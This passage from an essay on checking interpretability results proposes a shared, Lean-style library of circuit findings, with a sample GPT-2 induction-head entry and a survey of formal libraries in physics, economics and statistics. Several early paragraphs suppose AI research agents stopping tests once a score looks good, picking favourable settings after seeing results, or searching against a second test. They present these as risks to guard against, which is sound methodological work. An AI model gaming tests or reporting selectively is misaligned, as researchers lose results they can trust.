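Agents might also stop testing as soon as a score looks good. To guard against this, Asiaee uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often somebody checks them. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method, to confirm that a GPT-2 circuit with 13 attention heads recovered at least 90 percent of the model's behaviour on the name task.

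Stating the interventions in advance also prevents selective reporting. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 units whose activity varied most. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the reduced network agreed with the original 99 percent of the time. At 50 percent, agreement fell to 69 percent. An agent that could choose the swap rate after seeing the results would naturally report the 99 percent figure.

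More runs don't help if the test can't detect the error. As Asiaee acknowledges, a precise score may still fail to measure the mechanism researchers care about. The wrong explanation of the network that computes 1/x would get a perfect score even on a billion inputs.

Researchers can look for blind spots by testing an explanation on data its author did not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success on such data fruitfulness and count it among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They include data that somebody collected to prove the explanation wrong, which is a harder test than the one the flexible maps passed, a random sample of similar examples. A good test for an explanation of the adding network would be to swap z instead of x + y, or to swap both from different inputs.

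A second test also helps if it fails for different reasons. In the example with 10,000 attempts, another test with a 1 percent error rate would leave about one wrong explanation among the 100 right ones, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it missed half of the errors that the first test missed, about 50 wrong explanations would remain, a third of all those accepted. Lean's checkers have this problem when they share code. Causal scrubbing and IIA miss some of the same errors because both compare only outputs, so it would be better to pair one of them with a direct check of internal states.

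Researchers should also keep the second test hidden from the agents. If agents can run it as often as they like, they will search for explanations that pass both tests, and the second test's mistakes will no longer be independent of the search. For small networks, a stricter option is to replace sampling with a certificate like those of Hadad and colleagues. The result would then not depend on which inputs were sampled, but the circuit's description would still need a separate test.

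## What would a shared, machine-usable library of interpretability results need?

After an explanation of a circuit passes two independent tests, a person or AI agent who wants to build on it still has to find it, learn which model and inputs it covers, and repeat the tests. Mathlib and Lean make these steps easy for a theorem. A library of interpretability results would need its own versions of seven things mathematicians already have.

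### Seven requirements

| Requirement | How mathematicians meet it | What a library about networks would need |
|---|---|---|
| A language for claims | Lean statements | A fixed format for the part of the network, the intervention and the predicted effect |
| Agreed definitions | One definition of each concept in mathlib | One definition of terms such as "induction head", including thresholds |
| A repeatable test | Lean's kernel | A program that reruns the experiment and compares the result with the entry |
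| Recorded dependencies | Lean's record of the lemmas and axioms behind each proof | Links to the findings and replacement networks that a claim relies on |
| Fixed versions | A stated version of Lean and mathlib for each project | The exact weights, tokenizer, data and code |
| Review | Linters, reviewers and maintainers | Automatic reruns, and people who judge definitions and domains |
| A way to retract | Warnings on old names, and new checks after a kernel bug | A "withdrawn" mark that also alerts everyone who relied on the claim |

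People can agree on a bad definition. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) recommends proving that a new definition has the properties physicists expect, such as the right symmetries and special cases. These proofs work like the small tests programmers write for their code, and many physics projects won't accept a definition without them. A definition of "induction head" could have similar tests. It should include a head in a hand-built network that only matches and copies, and exclude a head that always attends to the previous token.

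A definition can also make a claim empty. Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that are named after a physical law but only unfold a definition that already contains the law. Similarly, if a library defined a deception feature as any feature labeled "deception", the claim that a model has a deception feature would pass automatically once any of its features had that label.

Lean tracks the axioms behind each proof, so a project can test automatically for new ones. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project that stores the expected axioms for all 56 of its declarations and runs a test that fails if a later change adds another. A library of interpretability results could use a similar test to flag when a claim begins to depend on a new replacement network.

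If the library used Lean for its statements, it would have to keep measured findings out of the axioms. Suppose one team reports that a head copies tokens, and another team, using a different test, reports that it doesn't. If both add their findings as axioms, the axioms contradict each other, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend the safer method of making the finding an assumption of each theorem that uses it. The theorem then applies only if the head copies tokens, and readers can decide whether the evidence for that is good enough.

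A model's version must specify details such as the attention mask and padding rule as well as the weights, because these also affect the computation, as George and colleagues warn.

Review is the hardest requirement to automate. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust. Trust by authority comes from a reviewer who has checked the work, while trust by reuse grows as other people's results depend on it. AI-written code usually lacks trust by authority, but AI systems can write many small checks that would fail if a definition were wrong, which strengthens trust by reuse.

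### A sample entry

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues, who described the name circuit, identified head 5 in layer 5 as an induction head. Here is how a library might record that claim, using real heads but made-up thresholds and measurements.

| Field | Sample content | A machine can check | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Layer 5, head 5 of GPT-2 small is an induction head (counting from 0) | That the model has such a head | Whether the name could mislead |
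| Weights identifier | SHA-256 hash of the weights file, and the tokenizer version | That the files match | Whether this model is worth studying |
| Definition | At least half of the head's attention goes to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and replacing the head's output lowers the right next token's probability by at least 0.01, both on average | Whether the measurements meet the thresholds | Whether these are the right conditions |
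| Declared domain | 50 different random tokens followed by the same 50 again, tested at positions 51 to 99 | That every test sequence has this form | Whether the result matters for ordinary text |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output with its output at the same position in another random sequence | That the code overwrites this value and no other | Whether this is a fair way to remove the head's contribution |
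| Measured effect | Attention of 0.90 ± 0.01, and a fall in probability of 0.06 ± 0.02, from 20,000 sequences (95 percent confidence for each) | The numbers, by running the test again | Whether the effect is large enough to be useful |
| Dependencies | Layer 4, head 11 is a previous-token head | That the linked entry exists and nobody has withdrawn it | Whether the list is complete |
| Known counterexamples | In the name task, later heads use this head's output to avoid a name | Each listed example | Whether the examples weaken the claim |

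The hash in the second row is a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight will almost certainly change the code. "Counting from 0" matters because a tool that counted from 1 would label the same component head 6 in layer 6.

If the token at position 60 in a test sequence of random tokens also occurs at position 10, an induction head should attend to position 11 and raise the probability of the token there. Random tokens are useful for this test because the model can't use meaning to predict the next one. But they differ from ordinary text, so any claim about real sentences would require testing the head on those too.

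There are about 10²³⁵ such sequences, so the measured effect has to be an estimate. For an average of 20,000 independent values between 0 and 1, the formula that Asiaee uses to plan tests gives a margin of about 0.0096. A change in probability can lie between −1 and 1, twice the range, so its margin is twice as large.

The dependency on head 11 is weaker than a dependency in Lean. If a lemma turns out to have no valid proof, every theorem that relies on it loses its proof too. But if somebody shows that head 11 does not carry information about the previous token, the measurements for head 5 will still be valid, and only the explanation of how head 5 finds its match will fail. A library should therefore store the measurement and the explanation as separate claims, so that withdrawing one does not remove the other.

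The counterexample comes from sentences such as "When Ana and Petr left the office, Petr gave the keys to". If the model copied the word after the first "Petr", it would predict "left". Wang and colleagues found that later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign that "Petr" has already appeared, which helps the model choose "Ana". The example is outside the declared domain, so it doesn't refute the entry. It would still matter to someone planning to switch off the head to stop the model from copying text.

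An empty list of counterexamples could mean that nobody has looked, and even a search like the one by Ladner and Althoff can miss the worst inputs. An entry should also record who searched, how, and for how long.

### What exists in late 2026

Researchers already share a lot of the material for such entries. Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues millions of features. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Circuit-tracing tools draw a graph of the features that contributed to a model's answer. TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene are software libraries for reading and overwriting a model's internal values.

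| Resource | What it records | What an entry would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | A feature's label, the texts on which it is most active, and the output tokens it promotes | The texts on which the label should hold, and a result that would refute it |
| Gemma Scope | The weights of the replacement networks, and how well they reconstruct the model's values | Claims about what particular features do, and limits on the worst errors |
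| Circuit-tracing tools | Features, their estimated influence on each other, and the error left over, for one prompt | A domain of more than one prompt, and a test on all of it |
| Intervention software | Code for an experiment, if the researcher saves it | The conclusion, its uncertainty and what it depends on |

Neuronpedia comes closest to a catalogue of findings. Visitors can try a feature on their own text or strengthen it to see how the model's answer changes, and programs can request the site's data. But two people could interpret a feature's short label differently and both think the examples support their interpretation.

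The replacement networks differ in design. According to Ladner and Althoff, Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder each use a different activation function, the step that determines which features are active. Gemma Scope also includes several autoencoders of different sizes for the same layer. Feature 1,000 in one is unrelated to feature 1,000 in another, so an entry has to identify the exact autoencoder as well as the model. To combine findings from two autoencoders, somebody would have to work out which features correspond, and some may have no counterpart.

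Circuit-tracing tools have a different limitation. Ladner and Althoff explain that they do not yet scale to the largest language models, so researchers trace circuits in a version of the model that contains replacement networks. Researchers can correct this version until it matches the original on one input, but Ladner and Althoff think such corrections partly defeat the purpose of reproducing the model's own mechanism. The resulting graph is a good source of hypotheses, which a researcher could then test on a declared domain.

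Intervention software comes closest to providing a common language. A few lines of code can specify exactly which attention head to overwrite and with what, and pyvene lets researchers share their interventions. There is no standard way to attach such code to a claim so that another program can find the claim, run the code and report whether the result still holds. Creating one looks like ordinary software work, though getting people to agree on the definitions would be harder.

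### Do AI agents do better research with such resources?

A direct test of whether a library of earlier findings helps would give the same agents the same questions about a model, with and without the library. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from formal mathematics, where provers solved fewer problems when Moalla and colleagues took away their search tools. The provers still had mathlib installed, so the result doesn't show how much the library itself helped.

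*Lean4Physics* (2025) attempts this kind of test in physics. It introduces a set of college-level problems and a small library of physical units, and tests language models with and without the library. Members of the Lean chat room were not convinced. One noted that scores were very low throughout and suggested that models had seen hardly any Lean code about units in training. ZhiKai Pong, who helps maintain a separate physics library with almost the same name, thought the paper did not make clear what the library contributed. A test of an interpretability library would need to make this clear, for example by comparing the full library with one of the same length about an unrelated model.

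Economics shows what can happen when agents have plenty of shared data but no exact check. David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich runs a programme in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that he and a colleague had an AI verifier examine 1,000 of the agents' papers. It found errors in every paper and severe ones in 842. A separate review of 100 human-written papers accepted at leading journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two reviews used different methods, and an AI verifier can flag errors that aren't there, so the figures don't show how much worse the agents are. Interpretability has one advantage over economics, because anyone can rerun an experiment on a network to check a result, which isn't possible with an event like a currency crisis.

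The case for a library is therefore plausible but untested. Krippendorf and colleagues expect each new result in physics to take less work as libraries grow, because most derivations reuse standard steps and the rest are small, checkable tasks of the kind AI does well. It is an open question whether findings about networks get reused that often. A finding about one attention head in GPT-2 may interest only people who study GPT-2, whereas a lemma about inequalities is useful in thousands of proofs.

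### Lean libraries for physics, computer science, economics and statistics

Researchers in several sciences have begun to build Lean libraries. These sciences, like interpretability, involve claims about things outside mathematics, so their libraries show how much a formal library can do for such claims.

Physlib contains definitions, theorems and calculations from physics. Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the approach with a particle of positive mass m and velocity v. They define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and Lean checks a proof that this is never negative. The proof is valid at any speed, but the formula becomes inaccurate near the speed of light. For an electron at 90 percent of that speed, ½mv² gives less than a third of the kinetic energy that relativity predicts. Lean can't detect this error because nothing in the definition refers to real electrons.

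Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Lean can check only the first, but that can still be valuable. One formalization showed that a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper missed some edge cases. Another checked the corrected proof of a quantum information theorem after someone had found a gap in the original argument.

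Other researchers can also build on the definitions. *Physics as Code* (2026) describes a Physlib formalization of the possible charges of particles in a certain class of theories. Later contributors can import these definitions and add new lemmas without restating all the conventions. Mathlib offers the same benefit, which is useful in physics because papers often leave conventions unstated.

*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a library intended to be for computer science what mathlib is for mathematics. One example is merge sort, a standard method that sorts each half of a list separately and then merges the halves by comparing their first items. The paper states a theorem that merge sort takes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons to sort n items, or 24 for a list of eight.

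To count comparisons, the programmer puts a tick mark before each one in the code, and Lean adds up the ticks. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a user could place the ticks wrongly. If the programmer forgot the ticks, Lean would count zero comparisons, and the theorem would still be true because zero is less than 24. Even a correct count doesn't determine how many seconds the program takes to run. A library about networks would have the same weakness wherever a person decides what the code should measure.

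EconLib, a project by Axiom Math, formalizes economic theory. Its first public result concerned Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about disagreement. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and then receive different information. If each knows the other's current estimate of some probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption Aumann had stated but never proved.

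When Scott Kominers, an economist at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap, they found the assumption sensible and supposed that Aumann had known about it, so "broken" is too strong. Aaronson mentions in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Kominers and a group from Axiom have since formalized the theorem. According to the page for Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, people cleaned up the final version by hand.

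Fortune reports that EconLib's founders hope to change how American law uses economic theory. Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in his antitrust work, doubts that proofs will settle court cases. In ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, he says the big disputes are over questions such as which companies compete in the same market. He thinks a Lean library would help economists build on each other's work, but doesn't think AI can formalize those disputes yet.

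The statistics libraries are newer. StatLib started in June 2026, according to Lean FRO, and in late November Reservoir (2026) still listed it as version 0.1.0. StatsMLlib, a separate project, covers probability, statistics and the theory of machine learning in 90 modules. Libraries like these could supply the theorem behind the margin of error in the sample entry. The theorem assumes that the 20,000 sequences are independent, and somebody would still have to check that the program generated them independently.

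In all these fields, Lean can check what follows from a model, but not whether the model fits the world. The gap is narrower in one way for interpretability, because a network is a file of numbers and a computer can calculate exactly what it does with any given input, which physicists can't do for an electron. The gap remains for words such as "deception", whose meaning a formal definition may not capture, and for claims about how a network will behave on inputs that nobody has specified.

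### Separate libraries and separate standards

The new libraries also show how easily a field ends up with several libraries instead of one. Physics has Physlib and the unrelated PhysLib, from *Lean4Physics*. Statistics has StatLib and StatsMLlib. Economics has EconLib and the library from *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), built for research on economics and computation. Even Physlib, which combines two earlier projects, still has two nearly separate halves with different conventions. Mathlib's founders avoided this by insisting on one repository from the start, when few people had existing code they wanted to keep.

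Unlike mathlib, Garg's library follows the structure of research papers and preserves their statements where possible. A language model writes the Lean code, Lean checks it, and people verify that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Contributors to the project, now called AppliedModelingLib, supply a validation report with each paper they formalize. This approach might suit interpretability at first, because researchers could record a paper's claims in its own terms and leave common definitions for later. But two entries about "induction heads" might then be about different things.

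Physlib compromises between strict review and easy contribution by dividing its library into two parts. The core has strict review, and every definition needs an explanation in terms of physics. The second part, PhyslibAlpha, accepts large or AI-written contributions after automatic checks and a quick review of whether the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable and is in the right place. If an update later breaks a contribution, the maintainers record that it broke but don't promise to repair it.

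Both parts depend on reviewers' time. Krippendorf and colleagues worry that reviewing gets too little credit now that AI has made new formalizations easy to produce. The Mathlib Initiative pays people to help with review, but Physlib has no equivalent, and a library about neural networks would also need to find people to do this work.

### Would early standards preserve the wrong concepts?

The main objection to starting such a library now is that researchers don't yet agree on the basic concepts. In 2023, OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. If the field had adopted the neuron as its standard unit that year, thousands of later entries might have taken the same form. Many researchers have since switched to the features of sparse autoencoders, each of which can involve many neurons, so no program could convert the old labels just by renaming them. A neuron-based standard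 would also have given people a reason to keep studying neurons, because findings in the standard format would have been easier to publish and cite. Physlib accepts only mainstream physics, which is sensible for a subject with textbooks, but a similar rule in interpretability could exclude good new ideas.

Mathlib's history suggests that a library can change its early choices. Its contributors have repeatedly replaced definitions and once moved the whole library to a new language. Baanen and colleagues describe a program that counts known workarounds in the code and posts a weekly report to the community. People pay more attention to the problems it counts, so the community also keeps a list of problems that are hard to measure. AI makes this upkeep less work. It can update thousands of entries after a change, look for duplicates and rewrite documentation that no longer matches the code.

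It can also rerun the experiments. Suppose a library has 10,000 entries like the sample, each entry needs 20,000 tests, and each test runs GPT-2 small three times on 100 tokens. A modern graphics processor doing 100 trillion operations a second would take about 41 hours to rerun them all. For a model a thousand times as large, it would take nearly five years. A company could spread the work over many processors, but an academic group might have to choose which entries to recheck.

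The reply is weaker when the concepts change. When mathlib's contributors replace a definition, Lean shows which proofs no longer work, and the old and new definitions usually describe the same mathematical idea. If researchers decided that features were the wrong unit, rerunning the old tests would only confirm the old answers, and somebody would have to think of new questions. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is still worse at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs, so researchers can't yet rely on it for this part of the work.

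A library can limit the damage by recording experiments in terms that don't depend on disputed concepts. In the sample entry, the weights, the test sequences, the overwritten value and the change in probability would still be meaningful if researchers abandoned the concept of induction heads. They would need to replace only the claim and the definition. An entry for a feature label would lose more, because the label is most of its content. Researchers could therefore standardize the format for experiments first and let several definitions of "feature" compete, though this would require some translation between definitions.
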